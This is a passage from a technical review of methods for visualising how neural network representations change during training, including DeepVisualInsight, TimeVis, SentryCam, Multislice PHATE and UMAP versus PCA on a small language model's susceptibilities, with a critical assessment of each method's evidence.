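$$L_{\text{rec}}=\frac{1}{ND}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{D}(1+g_{im})\,(x_{im}-\hat x_{im})^2 .$$

Here $\hat x_{im}$ is the decoded activation of unit $m$ for image $i$, and $g_{im}$ measures how strongly that unit affects the two highest class scores. Errors that could change the classifier's decision therefore count for more.

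The third term discourages the autoencoder from changing between epochs:

$$L_{\text{time}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e_i\,\lVert W_t-W_{t-1}\rVert^2 .$$

$W_t$ holds the autoencoder's weights at epoch $t$, and $e_i$ is the share of image $i$'s nearest neighbours that stayed the same since the previous epoch. The penalty on changing the weights should weaken when the representation changes. But the change in weights is the same for every image, so only the average of the $e_i$ matters. If one class, containing a tenth of the images, loses all its old neighbours and the other nine classes keep theirs, the average falls only from 1 to 0.9 and the penalty barely weakens.

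On ResNet18 classifiers trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, DeepVisualInsight beat two-dimensional PCA at preserving neighbours, nearby boundary points and the classifier's predictions after decoding. It was about as good as UMAP at preserving neighbours and much better at preserving boundary points. It was also far slower, taking about 793 seconds to fit on CIFAR-10, compared with 50 seconds for UMAP and 0.8 seconds for PCA.

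The measure of consistency over time is the correlation between the share of neighbours an image kept and the distance its dot moved. If an image keeps its neighbours, its dot should move little, so a more negative correlation is better. The table shows the results for test images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP, starting from the previous epoch's model | −0.45 | −0.58 | −0.61 |
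| DeepVisualInsight without $L_{\text{time}}$ | −0.46 | −0.47 | −0.29 |
| DeepVisualInsight | −0.50 | −0.61 | −0.63 |

The time penalty helped a lot on Fashion-MNIST but only a little on CIFAR-10. The full method was slightly better than the UMAP variant on all three datasets. The comparison over time did not include PCA, even though PCA fitted once to all epochs had tracked movement best in Vernier and colleagues' benchmark.

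The developers also gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels, so they knew which images should behave differently. In the plots, correctly labelled images moved smoothly into the region of their label within the first few epochs. The mislabelled images stayed in their original regions well into training, and some moved to the region of the wrong label only in late epochs. The plots can therefore show some real differences in when a network learns particular images.

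In *Temporality Spatialization*, Yang, Lin and colleagues report two kinds of error in DeepVisualInsight, which several of them helped build. Between epochs 97 and 100 of a CIFAR-10 run, one dot moved back and forth although its activations and neighbours stayed the same. In the opposite error, a dot stood still while its activations changed a lot. They attribute the false motion to the retraining at each epoch and the frozen dots to the time penalty.

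TimeVis, the same group's replacement for the earlier method, trains a single autoencoder for all epochs. It builds one graph that links each image to its nearest neighbours in the same epoch and to the most similar versions of itself at other epochs. The autoencoder learns from this graph with the same kinds of neighbour, boundary and reconstruction losses as before, without a separate time penalty.

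With a single encoder, an image whose activations don't change can't move on the page. A sudden change is also more likely to stay sudden than in Dynamic t-SNE, which always ties adjacent epochs together. In TimeVis, a version of an image from before a jump will usually be most similar to other versions from before the jump. But like any fixed map, the encoder can show motion when a representation merely rotates. Unlike an orthogonal projection, it can also turn a small change in the activations into a large movement on the page.

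TimeVis took 67 minutes to process 160 epochs of CIFAR-10 training, compared with about 14 hours for DeepVisualInsight. On the correlation measure above, TimeVis was better on CIFAR-10 (−0.27 against −0.24) and MNIST (−0.54 against −0.47) but worse on Fashion-MNIST (−0.16 against −0.32). DeepVisualInsight was also better at boundaries. Scores from different papers are not comparable, since DeepVisualInsight scored −0.50 on CIFAR-10 in its original paper and −0.24 in the TimeVis paper.

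Yang and colleagues added a measure that covers more than two consecutive epochs. For each image, they ranked the other epochs by how far its activations had moved, then ranked them again by distance on the page. The two rankings agreed better in TimeVis, especially late in training.

TimeVis can run only after training ends. In *Neural Surveillance*, Yang and Dong (2024) built SentryCam, a monitor that plots representations during training. It links each image to earlier versions of itself at gaps that are powers of two, so at epoch 100 it uses epochs 98, 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36. The strength of a link is the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations, which ignores their overall size. An autoencoder then minimises UMAP's loss on this graph plus a reconstruction loss. The plot for an epoch never uses later epochs, so separation that develops later can't affect it.

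Yang and Dong tested SentryCam on residual networks and vision transformers, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and FOOD101, a collection of food photographs in 101 classes. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a plot appeared on average 66 seconds, or about six epochs of training, after its checkpoint. The average delay was about 5,100 seconds with TimeVis and 12,400 with DeepVisualInsight. SentryCam matched or beat both methods at preserving neighbours and on trustworthiness, and was about as good as TimeVis at ranking epochs.

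DeepVisualInsight scored best on the ranking test for a ResNet50 on FOOD101, but its plot had collapsed into one long cluster. The ranking measure compares each image only with itself at other epochs, so a plot could score perfectly if all images moved along the same line in the right order, even if it showed nothing about the classes. A high score for consistency over time means little unless the plot also preserves neighbours within each epoch.

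Xianglin Yang is the first author of the papers on all three systems, and the two later papers compare the systems only with one another. The evidence in these papers supports learned maps over PCA for showing neighbours and boundaries at a given epoch, but it does not show that learned maps track movement better than a fixed linear projection.

### Axes tied to task variables

If researchers know which quantities matter in a task, they can require the plot's axes to track those quantities. In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks with 250 hidden units to make decisions from two noisy streams of evidence, with a cue indicating which stream counts. A stream's coherence is the difference between its two input signals, and it gives the direction and strength of the evidence.

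The researchers used an autoencoder to compress the hidden activations $A$ into three numbers $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, with the loss

$$\lVert A-\hat A\rVert^2-0.1\,\bigl[R(c_1,\text{primary coherence})+R(c_2,\text{secondary coherence})\bigr].$$

$\hat A$ is the reconstruction and $R$ is the correlation. The second term encourages the first two axes to correlate with the two coherences, so that plots from different stages of training have the same orientation. In an untrained network, the paths for different inputs were tangled. Partway through training, they spread out along the axis for primary coherence, and by the end the network also had a separate resting state for each of the two decisions.

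Part of this picture comes from the loss, which rewards the encoder for finding the coherences. The network receives the evidence as input, so its activations can contain the coherences before it has learned anything. A plot arranged by coherence therefore doesn't prove that the network uses coherence, or that coherence is the main way the activations vary. Other patterns may have to share the third axis. But the reward didn't force a tidy result, since the untrained network's plot remained tangled.

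The length of the spread is even harder to interpret. Multiplying $c_1$ by ten leaves its correlation with coherence unchanged, and the decoder can reverse the multiplication, so a longer shape on the plot could reflect a change in the autoencoder's scale. To check whether the activations themselves have spread out, one could measure the distances between the average activations for different coherences, using all 250 units. Refitting the autoencoder without the reward, or with the coherence values shuffled between trials, would show how much of the arrangement depends on the supervision.

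Kononov and colleagues have stronger evidence for the two decision states, because they also analysed the network's dynamics directly. During training, accuracy rose above 50% when the network acquired two stable states, one for each choice.

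## What does Multislice PHATE show about hidden units during training?

Multislice PHATE (M-PHATE) plots hidden units, whereas most of the plots in the previous section show inputs. It draws one dot for each unit at each epoch, so a unit's history becomes a trail of dots. It connects the epochs in its neighbour graph before placing any dots.

In its developers' tests, M-PHATE was better than t-SNE or ordinary PHATE at showing which units respond alike and how quickly they change. The developers also used it to study how networks forget old tasks and memorise training data. Their evidence on both questions is weaker than the published correlations suggest.

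### How PHATE measures distance

*Visualizing Structure and Transitions in High-Dimensional Biological Data* (Moon, van Dijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced PHATE, a method designed for data such as the gene activity of developing cells, where one type of cell gradually turns into another. t-SNE tends to break such sequences into separate clusters. PHATE is meant to keep them whole by computing where random walks through the data would lead.

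It first gives each pair of points an affinity, which is high only for close neighbours. If a point's $k$-th nearest neighbour is at distance $\sigma$, its affinity to a point at distance $d$ is $\exp(-(d/\sigma)^\alpha)$. Moon and colleagues find that $k$ around 5 and $\alpha$ around 10 work well. PHATE averages the affinities in the two directions and divides each row of the resulting table by its sum. Row $i$ of this new matrix $P$ holds the chances of stepping from point $i$ to every other point, and row $i$ of $P^t$ holds the chances of being at each point after $t$ steps. The distance between two points compares their rows:

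$$\lVert \log P^t_i-\log P^t_j\rVert .$$

Finally, multidimensional scaling turns these distances into positions on the page with as little stress as possible.

To see the effect, take four points in a row, A, B, C and D. At each step, a walk either stays where it is or moves to an adjacent point, all with equal chances. After three steps, the chances are:

| Start | At A | At B | At C | At D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
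| A | 35% | 40% | 19% | 6% |
| B | 27% | 34% | 26% | 13% |

The rows for C and D mirror these. PHATE's distances from A are 0.94 to B, 1.99 to C and 2.79 to D, so it recovers the row almost exactly, although A has no direct link to C or D.

The logarithm gives distant points more weight. Few walks from A or B reach D, but walks from B reach it more than twice as often as walks from A. This difference accounts for 80% of the squared distance between A and B, but would account for only 28% without the logarithm.

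A larger $t$ smooths out noise, but very long walks end up in much the same places wherever they start. PHATE sets $t$ using an entropy that roughly measures how many eigenvalues of $P^t$ are still large. As $t$ grows, the entropy falls quickly while the extra steps remove noise, then slowly once they begin to remove structure. PHATE uses a $t$ near the bend in the curve where the fall slows.

Moon and colleagues compared PHATE with 11 other methods on simulated gene data. They scored each picture by how well its distances matched distances along the noise-free data, and PHATE did best in 22 of 24 comparisons. They devised this score themselves, and it favors methods that preserve long-range structure, which PHATE is designed to do and t-SNE largely does not. PHATE also produces the same picture with any random seed.

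### Links within and across epochs

To apply PHATE to training, Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*, recorded every hidden unit's activations on the same $p$ inputs at every epoch. They z-scored them, which means subtracting each unit's mean at that epoch and dividing by its standard deviation. If the responses of two units have correlation $r$, their squared distance after z-scoring is

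$$2p(1-r).$$

M-PHATE therefore compares units by the pattern of their responses and ignores the strength. This makes units from different layers comparable, but it also hides some changes. In the four-input example from the start, doubling unit 2 would not move any dot. The quarter turn would move both units a long way, because each unit's responses after the turn are uncorrelated with its responses before it. This movement correctly shows that the individual units changed, but the layer as a whole may have lost no information.

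Let $d$ be the distance between the z-scored responses of unit $i$ at epoch $\tau$ and unit $j$ at epoch $\upsilon$. The weight of the link between them is

$$K\bigl((\tau,i),(\upsilon,j)\bigr)=\begin{cases}\exp\bigl(-(d/\sigma_{\tau,i})^{\alpha}\bigr) & \text{if }\tau=\upsilon,\\[2pt] \exp\bigl(-d^2/\epsilon^2\bigr) & \text{if }i=j,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The top line links different units at the same epoch, and the middle line links a unit to itself at other epochs. Different units at different epochs have no direct link. Gigante and colleagues average $K$ with its transpose, divide each row by its sum and use the result as PHATE's matrix $P$. They set the parameter $\gamma$ to 0, which in the PHATE software replaces the logarithm with a square root, so distant points have somewhat less influence than in the example above.

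The bandwidth $\sigma_{\tau,i}$ is the distance from unit $i$ to its second-nearest unit at that epoch, and $\alpha$ is 5. A unit at distance $\sigma_{\tau,i}$ gets a weight of 0.37, and one 1.5 times as far away gets 0.0005. By contrast, $\epsilon$ is a single value for all units and epochs, the average distance from a unit to the 25th-nearest version of itself. Because $\epsilon$ is fixed, a unit that changes quickly has weak links to its own past and future, and the picture can show the change as a large gap. A bandwidth that adapted to each unit's speed would hide this, much as t-SNE hides differences in density.

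With these settings, a unit's links to itself at other epochs can easily outweigh its links to other units. For example, if a unit's responses change at a constant speed in one direction, its 25th-nearest version is 13 epochs away, and its links to itself add up to about 22. Its links to the two nearest units at the same epoch add up to at most 1.4. If all other units are much farther away, the walk stays with the same unit in roughly 95% of its steps.

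One reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, therefore found it unsurprising that the pictures mainly show unit trajectories over time. However, the kernel doesn't contain the order of the epochs. Storing them in shuffled order would give the same picture, so when the dots line up from early to late, the activations did change gradually. Random drift is also gradual, so a useful baseline would be M-PHATE applied to simulated units that take random steps of the same sizes as the real ones.

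### The comparison on MNIST

Gigante and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 64 units on MNIST for 300 epochs, reaching 96% validation accuracy. In the M-PHATE plot, which has 57,600 dots, the trails make large jumps early in training and smaller ones later. Late in training, units that respond most strongly to the same digit cluster, including units from different layers.

To measure how faithful the plots were, they computed neighbourhood preservation with $k=10$, both among different units at the same epoch and for each unit across epochs. They also computed the rank correlation between how fast the units moved in the plot and how fast the validation loss changed. They tested PHATE, t-SNE, diffusion maps and Isomap, each with and without M-PHATE's links. Diffusion maps use leading eigenvectors of $P$ as coordinates, and Isomap applies multidimensional scaling to the lengths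 of the shortest paths through a neighbour graph.

| Method | Neighbours within an epoch | Neighbours across epochs | Correlation with change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-PHATE | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Ordinary PHATE | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Diffusion maps with M-PHATE's links | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary diffusion maps | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Isomap with M-PHATE's links | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
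| Ordinary Isomap | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| t-SNE with M-PHATE's links | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary t-SNE | 0.06 | 0.96 | −0.04 |
| Expected by chance | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 |

The links raise PHATE's score from 0.05 to 0.26 within epochs and from 0.47 to 0.95 across epochs, and they raise its correlation with the loss from 0.25 to 0.81. They also improve all the other methods' scores except t-SNE's score across epochs, which falls slightly. PHATE does better than the other methods with the same links, so its results don't come from the links alone.

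With 192 units, the chance level for neighbours within an epoch is 10/191, or 0.05. Ordinary PHATE, Isomap and t-SNE are therefore barely better than random, or no better, at showing which units are alike at a given epoch. t-SNE probably fails because a point's nearest neighbours are mostly the same unit at other epochs. Gigante and colleagues used the default settings, and with the usual perplexity of 30, the same unit's 299 other points can fill most of a point's neighbourhood. A perplexity of several hundred might have helped, but they did not test this.

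M-PHATE's score of 0.26 is five times chance, but about three in four neighbours within an epoch are still wrong. Its plots are better for following broad groups of units than for deciding whether two particular units respond alike. The same reviewer found that crowded dots made the arrangement within an epoch hard to see.

The correlation with the loss is harder to interpret. Both the activations and the loss usually change less and less as training goes on, so any plot that shows this slowdown will score well. Gigante and colleagues don't report the correlation for the original activations, which would show what score a faithful plot should have.

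The most important gap in the comparison is the lack of a linear method. PCA fitted once to all epochs would have been quick to run, and it tracked movement better than any other method in Vernier and colleagues' benchmark. The results therefore show that M-PHATE improves on several nonlinear methods, but not that it beats a fixed linear projection.

### Forgetting earlier tasks

A network that learns several tasks in sequence often forgets the earlier ones. Gigante and colleagues studied this in a network with two layers of 400 units and five tasks. Each task was to tell two MNIST digits apart. They used three settings. In the task setting, each task has its own output layer. In the domain setting, all tasks share one output layer with two units. In the class setting, the network has to choose among all ten digits without being given the task an image comes from.

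In each setting, the researchers trained the network with the optimiser Adagrad, with the optimiser Adam, and with Adam plus rehearsal, which mixes some images from earlier tasks into each batch. Each task lasted four epochs, and they recorded the activations every 50 batches. In the M-PHATE plots of networks trained with Adam alone, the arrangement of units collapsed when the task changed. They concluded that the best networks preserve the arrangement of their units.

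To quantify this, they clustered the units in the plot before and after each change of task and compared the two clusterings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They averaged the index over the four changes of task, several numbers of clusters and 20 random seeds.

| Setting | Training | Final validation loss | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
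| Task | Adam | 0.042 | 0.716 |
| Task | Rehearsal | 0.047 | 0.741 |
| Task | Adagrad | 0.104 | 0.772 |
| Domain | Adagrad | 0.462 | 0.768 |
| Domain | Rehearsal | 0.709 | 0.719 |
| Domain | Adam | 1.062 | 0.740 |
| Class | Adagrad | 1.884 | 0.632 |
| Class | Rehearsal | 2.904 | 0.614 |
| Class | Adam | 4.156 | 0.466 |

The text ranks rehearsal best, followed by Adagrad and then Adam, but in the table Adam has the lowest loss in the task setting and Adagrad has the lowest in the other two. The ranking may refer to accuracy, which the table omits and which can order methods differently than loss does.

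The preprint also reports a strong negative correlation between the index and the loss but prints it as 0.94. Recomputing it from the table gives −0.95, so the minus sign is evidently missing. The rank correlation is only −0.68, and the ordinary correlation weakens to −0.12 without the three class-setting networks. The strong correlation therefore arises mainly because the class setting is the hardest and disturbs the units most.

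The comparison is fairer within each setting, and there the results are mixed. In the class setting, networks that preserved more structure had lower losses, as the researchers claim. In the task setting, the order is reversed. In the domain setting, Adam had the highest loss but preserved more structure than rehearsal did. The published version of *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* reports a similar correlation, with a magnitude of 0.86, for the same experiment on CIFAR-10. Repeating the experiment on other images is helpful, but the same difference between settings could explain this correlation too.

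The collapse may still be real, because Adam's index of 0.466 in the class setting is far below all the others. Clustering the original activations instead of the plotted points would show whether the collapse depends on the projection.

The plots also show a difference between layers that isn't visible in the loss. After each change of task, the second layer changed mostly within the first two or three of the task's 16 recordings, while the first layer kept changing throughout. SVCCA found that lower layers settle first in ordinary training. The two findings don't contradict each other, because a sudden change of task requires the upper layer to adapt.

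### Memorisation and the spread of units

In the paper's other study, Gigante and colleagues tested whether M-PHATE can distinguish networks that learn general rules from those that memorise. They trained eight networks with three layers of 128 units on MNIST. One had no special treatment. Five were regularised, either with dropout, which switches off random units during training, or with an L1 or L2 penalty on the weights or the activations. The other two trained on images with shuffled labels or random pixels, which a network can fit only by memorising them.

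For each network, the researchers measured the spread of the units in the M-PHATE plot at every epoch and added up these variances. They compared the total with the gap between training and validation loss. *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* gives these results:

| Network | Gap in loss | Summed variance |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | −0.09 | 382 |
| L1 penalty on weights | 0.02 | 141 |
| L2 penalty on weights | 0.03 | 50 |
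| No special treatment | 0.04 | 46 |
| L1 penalty on activations | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| L2 penalty on activations | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Random pixels | 0.92 | 0.03 |

The rank correlation is −0.98. The networks fall into two groups, one with variances of 46 or more and the other with variances below 0.5. If the order within each group were random, this division alone would give a correlation of −0.76 on average. The two rankings also agree almost perfectly within each group, but several of the gaps differ by only 0.01, so another training run could easily change the order.

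The researchers repeated the analysis using only training images to make the plots. The rank correlation was −0.95, and the published version reports a correlation with a magnitude of 0.97 on CIFAR-10. The division into two groups therefore seems robust, but the variances are less so. With training images, dropout's total variance fell from 382 to 59, below the total for the L1 penalty on weights.

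If the result holds more widely, it could help someone who has no validation data. But eight networks are too few to establish what level of variance should count as a warning. Variances also may not be comparable between networks, because PHATE chooses the number of steps $t$ separately for each one, and longer walks make all points look more alike. A simpler check would be the average correlation between the units' responses, which measures how alike the units are without a plot. Comparing the two measures would show whether M-PHATE adds anything.

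Gigante and colleagues suggest that a network memorising shuffled labels must rely on tiny differences between images, so most of its units stay silent for most images, which makes the units similar. The small gap between training and validation loss casts doubt on this explanation. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a network that had memorised the shuffled labels would have a training loss near 0. Its loss on correctly labelled validation images would be unlikely to fall below 2.3, the loss from giving all ten digits equal probability. A gap of 0.15 suggests that the network had memorised very little. Its units may have been similar because it had learned little at all.

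The paper offers a similar explanation for the penalties on activations, which it suggests reduce variability and so exaggerate small differences. But z-scoring removes the size of a unit's responses, so weaker activations can't bring the dots together unless the response patterns also become more alike. For dropout, the paper proposes that switching off units at random gives them different training signals and so leads them to specialise. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

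### Recurrent networks and later use

A unit in a recurrent network has different activations at each time step as well as at each epoch. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues, 2024) ext(ends) the method to plot one dot for each combination of unit, time step and epoch. This version, MM-PHATE, links different units at the same time step and epoch, and links each unit to itself at all other time steps and epochs.

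The main MM-PHATE example is an LSTM with 20 units that predicts the direction of a monkey's reach from recordings of its brain activity. With $k=5$, MM-PHATE kept 62% of a unit's nearest neighbours among the other units, compared with 42% for PCA, 44% for t-SNE and 29% for UMAP. Chance is 5/19, or 26%. For neighbouring time steps of the same unit, MM-PHATE kept 79% and PCA 71%. MM-PHATE's advantage over PCA, a linear method, is much smaller than M-PHATE's advantage over ordinary t-SNE. The scores compare only dots from the same epoch, so they don't measure how well each method preserves changes during training.

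Xie and colleagues also simulated units driven by a system that switches from settling at a point to circling around it. MM-PHATE showed this switch clearly, while PCA, t-SNE and UMAP mostly showed the oscillations growing. The comparison favours MM-PHATE because it z-scores the activations. For the other three methods, the paper describes only subtracting the mean, which leaves the growth in the data.

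The evidence from the trained network is stronger because it includes measurements made outside the plot. Between epochs 30 and 50, the units moved closer together in the MM-PHATE plot at early time steps and spread out at later ones. Over the same epochs, linear classifiers became steadily better at predicting the correct direction from the later time steps, but improved only briefly on the early ones. After about epoch 90, the units at early time steps kept spreading out but the classifiers did not improve, so more spread did not mean more useful information. In the MNIST study, by contrast, more spread went with better generalisation.

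Xie and colleagues also used the plot to sort the units into groups of 12 and 8 by how much each unit's position varied over the time steps. A network built from the more variable group was much more accurate than one built from the other. Testing random groups of the same sizes would show how much of this difference comes from the sorting.

In a second LSTM, which recognised human activities from smartphone sensors, MM-PHATE showed a reorganisation around epoch 7, when accuracy rose sharply. All these networks are small. Xie and colleagues note that the table of links grows quickly with the number of units, time steps and epochs, and that abrupt changes in training may be hard to interpret because the method encodes continuity.

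Independent tests of M-PHATE and MM-PHATE seem to be rare. Two of M-PHATE's four developers, Gal Mishne and Adam Charles, also worked on MM-PHATE. *Deep multimodal representations and classification of first-episode psychosis via live face processing* applies a related method, t-PHATE, to an LSTM's states, but follows them over the time points of the input rather than over training.

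## What did UMAP and PCA each reveal about a small language model's development?

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang and colleagues applied PCA and UMAP to the same measurements of one small language model during training. Their results allow a direct comparison of a linear and a nonlinear method, which the M-PHATE experiments on MNIST did not. PCA isolated a circuit that other researchers had already found and measured its growth. UMAP also showed this growth, and it led the researchers to a group of tokens they were not looking for, which a plot of the leading principal components hides.

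### Susceptibilities

Each dot in these plots is a token (a word, a piece of a word or a space) in its context. Its coordinates are not activations but susceptibilities, which *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced. A susceptibility describes how the loss on one token varies together with the damage from small changes to one part of the network, here an attention head, which brings information from earlier tokens to the current one.

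To measure it, the researchers start from the trained weights $w^*$ and draw many slightly different settings $w$, favouring those with low loss. For a head $C$, let $\phi_C(w)=L(w)-L(w^*)$ be the rise in the average loss $L$ when only that head's weights change. Let $\ell_{xy}(w)=-\log p(y\mid x,w)$ be the loss on token $y$ after context $x$. The susceptibility is

$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(\phi_C,\;\ell_{xy}-L\bigr).$$

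Suppose that three changes to a head raise the average loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and raise the loss on one token, relative to the average, by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The covariance is 0.00067, so the susceptibility is −0.00067. Damaging the head raises the loss on this token more than on most, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". If the token's relative loss fell by the same amounts, the susceptibility would be +0.00067. They call this "suppression", because the head seems to make the token less likely, perhaps by favouring a different one.

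Susceptibilities differ from activations, which a language model computes from the context $x$ before it receives the next token. If a text can continue with either "sat" or "ran", both continuations have the same activations at that point, but they can have very different susceptibilities. Two nearby dots in the plots are therefore tokens whose predictions depend on the 16 heads in similar ways, even though the network may represent their contexts quite differently.

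### The model and its stages

The model has about 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads each. It trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large collection of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text. Wang and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each of 13 datasets, giving a table of 260,000 rows and 16 columns, one per head. They standardised the columns and made UMAP plots of the table at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. They also examined three more models with different random seeds.

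They chose these steps to match stages that *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) had identified in the same model. Hoogland and colleagues tracked the local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity described earlier, and placed a boundary between stages wherever its curve levelled off. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and attention heads during each stage.

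| Steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | predicts the next token from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | previous-token heads form |
| 8,500–17,000 | induction heads form |
| 17,000–50,000 | no major change identified |

The induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, forms in the third and fourth stages. If a text contains "the cat" and later "the" again, the circuit raises the probability of "cat". This requires two layers. In the first, a previous-token head adds to each token information about the one before it, so the position of "cat" records that "the" came before. In the second, an induction head at the later "the" attends to a position with that record and copies the token there. This model has two previous-token heads and two induction heads. Baker and colleagues also count a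 head that attends to the current token as part of the circuit.

The researchers picked the four checkpoints from stages they already knew, so the plots test whether each method can show a change that other measurements had established. They are not evidence for where the stages begin and end.

### The induction circuit in PCA

Baker and colleagues first applied PCA to each layer of the finished model separately. The first component accounted for 95.34% of the variance in the first layer and 99.14% in the second, and was nearly uniform across heads. It separates word endings, which the heads broadly suppress, from spaces and the starts of words, which they broadly express. Baker and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the model has learned to divide text into words.

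The method of estimating susceptibilities may account for some of this component's size. A covariance is an average of products minus a product of averages. Here, the average of $\ell_{xy}-L$ comes from changes to all the network's weights, while the other averages come from changes to one head. Every head's column therefore includes the same list of token averages, multiplied by a constant for that head, which makes the columns more alike whatever the heads do. So a share of 95% or 99% doesn't show that the heads mostly do the same job. The shared list is still informative, since it reflects which tokens' losses rise most when all the weights are changed.

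The second component is the most informative, although it held only 1.83% of the variance in the first layer and 0.39% in the second. Its loadings, the weights it gives to the heads, were positive for all five heads of the induction circuit and negative for the other eleven. If the signs were random, they would match the circuit exactly in both layers in about one of 16,000 models. The component also separates repeated sequences from word endings. Baker and colleagues found the circuit in the second component of all four models, although different heads form it in each. The third component seems related to closing brackets, but its match with the heads that earlier research had linked to brackets is less exact.

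Ten new token samples gave similar loadings, so these small components are not sampling noise. A trajectory PCA over all of training also separated the induction heads from the rest of the second layer.

Wang and colleagues ran a single PCA on all 16 heads. The first component held 98.81% of the variance at step 900 and 95.19% at the end of training, when the second held 2.62%. Width scales with the square root of variance, so the cloud of tokens was at least nine times as long as it was wide at step 900 and about six times at the end. The second component is less clean than in Baker and colleagues' version because it partly contrasts the layers, with loadings that are broadly positive in the first layer and negative in the second. Within each layer, though, the circuit's heads have the highest loadings.

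Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when the induction heads formed, the second principal component's share of the variance among tokens that continue a repeated sequence rose from 2.3% to 6.4%.

The UMAP plots show this change as a thickening of a long, thin cloud that Wang and colleagues call the "rainbow serpent". At step 9,000, different kinds of token are still mixed across its width. By step 17,500, repeated sequences lie along one side and word endings along the other. To relate this shape to PCA, the researchers added artificial points along each principal component and let UMAP place them. The first component ran along the length of the cloud and the second across it. UMAP evens out density, so the thickness in the plots does not measure the cloud's actual width. The rise from 2.3% to 6.4% is much better evidence that the cloud widened.

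Neither method dates the change precisely, so averages over each kind of token are more useful for that. The average susceptibility of repeated sequences rose slowly from around step 2,000, then rapidly from shortly before step 10,000. The slow start agrees with Hoogland and colleagues' finding that the circuit's heads begin to write to and read from the same directions during the second stage, before their attention patterns change much.

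### Spaces sorted by the spaces before them

The other large change in the UMAP plots, which was unexpected, involved spacing tokens (spaces, line breaks and tabs). At step 9,000, a cluster of them had separated from the main cloud. By step 17,500 the cluster had joined the cloud on one side, and by the end of training it had joined on the other side as well, forming what Wang and colleagues call the "spacing fin". Tokens in the fin follow runs of other spacing tokens. These runs get longer on average towards the outer edge, where some tokens follow hundreds of spaces. Long runs of spaces are common in computer code, and this model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, often keeps spaces as separate tokens.

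The researchers varied UMAP's settings to check that the cluster was not an artefact. The detached cluster at step 9,000 remained separate when they raised `n_neighbors` from 45 to 125. They also made plots with values from 15 to the equivalent of about 8,000, using a smaller sample for the largest, and dismissed any feature that did not appear in all of them. Changing `min_dist` made little difference. These checks make it unlikely that the cluster is an artefact of one setting. But UMAP can exaggerate gaps at any setting, so the plots don't establish how wide the gap is in the original 16 dimensions. Comparing the cluster's distance from other tokens with the distances inside it, both measured in those dimensions, would settle that.

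A check in the original space shows more convincingly that the sorting by run length is in the data and is not an artifact of UMAP. Wang and colleagues averaged each head's susceptibility over all spacing tokens with at least a given number of spacing tokens before them. As they raised this minimum from 1 to 80, the averages moved steadily away from those of ordinary spaces.

The researchers suggest that the model counts spaces, but this is less certain. A long run of spaces makes another space easier to predict, so the heads could be responding to how predictable the token is. Position is another possible cause. A token that follows 80 spaces is at least 80 tokens into its text, and Baker and colleagues found that susceptibilities tend to rise with context length. Comparing spaces at the same position but after runs of different lengths would help separate these explanations. Wang and colleagues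 acknowledge that they cannot fully explain how the heads would count.

All four models developed a fin, but the early detachment appeared in only two of them. Someone who had seen only the first model could easily have mistaken the detachment for a regular stage of development.

### Would PCA have found the spacing tokens?

The usual PCA plot would have missed the fin. When Wang and colleagues plotted the first three principal components, repeated sequences were visibly separated, but the fin's tokens formed a dense clump inside the main cloud. The researchers infer that the information separating these tokens lies in the fourth component or later. Together, those components explain only 1.6% of the variance. The fourth, fifth and sixth explain 0.33%, 0.28% and 0.22%, so their variance gives no reason to choose any of them for a plot.

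UMAP can pick up directions with so little variance because it uses only near neighbours. The standardised table has a total variance of 16, so the standard deviation is about 3.9 along the first component and 0.23 along the fourth. If the tokens follow a bell curve along the first component, roughly 2,700 of the 260,000 lie within 0.05 of any given position near the middle, so they are nearly tied on that component. Which of them become a token's 45 nearest neighbours depends on the other 15 directions, despite their small share of the total variance.

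Linear methods could also find this structure. A table with 16 columns has only 16 principal components, few enough to inspect individually. For example, Wang and colleagues found that a streak of numbers in the UMAP plot also appears in the fifth component. The steady shift in the averages suggests that some weighted sum of the 16 susceptibilities would put spacing tokens roughly in order of run length. A regression on run length would find such a sum quickly, but a researcher would first have to think of sorting spaces this way. UMAP was useful because it prompted that idea, and the linear averages then helped to test it.

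### Changing the training text

If the second principal component and the fin reflect what the model learned, changing the relevant training text should change them. Wang and Murfet (2026) tested both predictions in *Patterning* by training new models with the same design.

For the induction circuit, the researchers weighted each token's training loss according to its position on the second principal component. They multiplied the loss by zero, one, two or four for tokens at the end associated with repeated sequences, and trained four models with each weight. They measured the circuit by its heads' attention patterns, which do not depend on susceptibilities. Induction heads almost entirely failed to form with a weight of zero, and formed earlier and more strongly with weights of two and four. Models trained with a weight of one typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those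 trained with a weight of four often had three.

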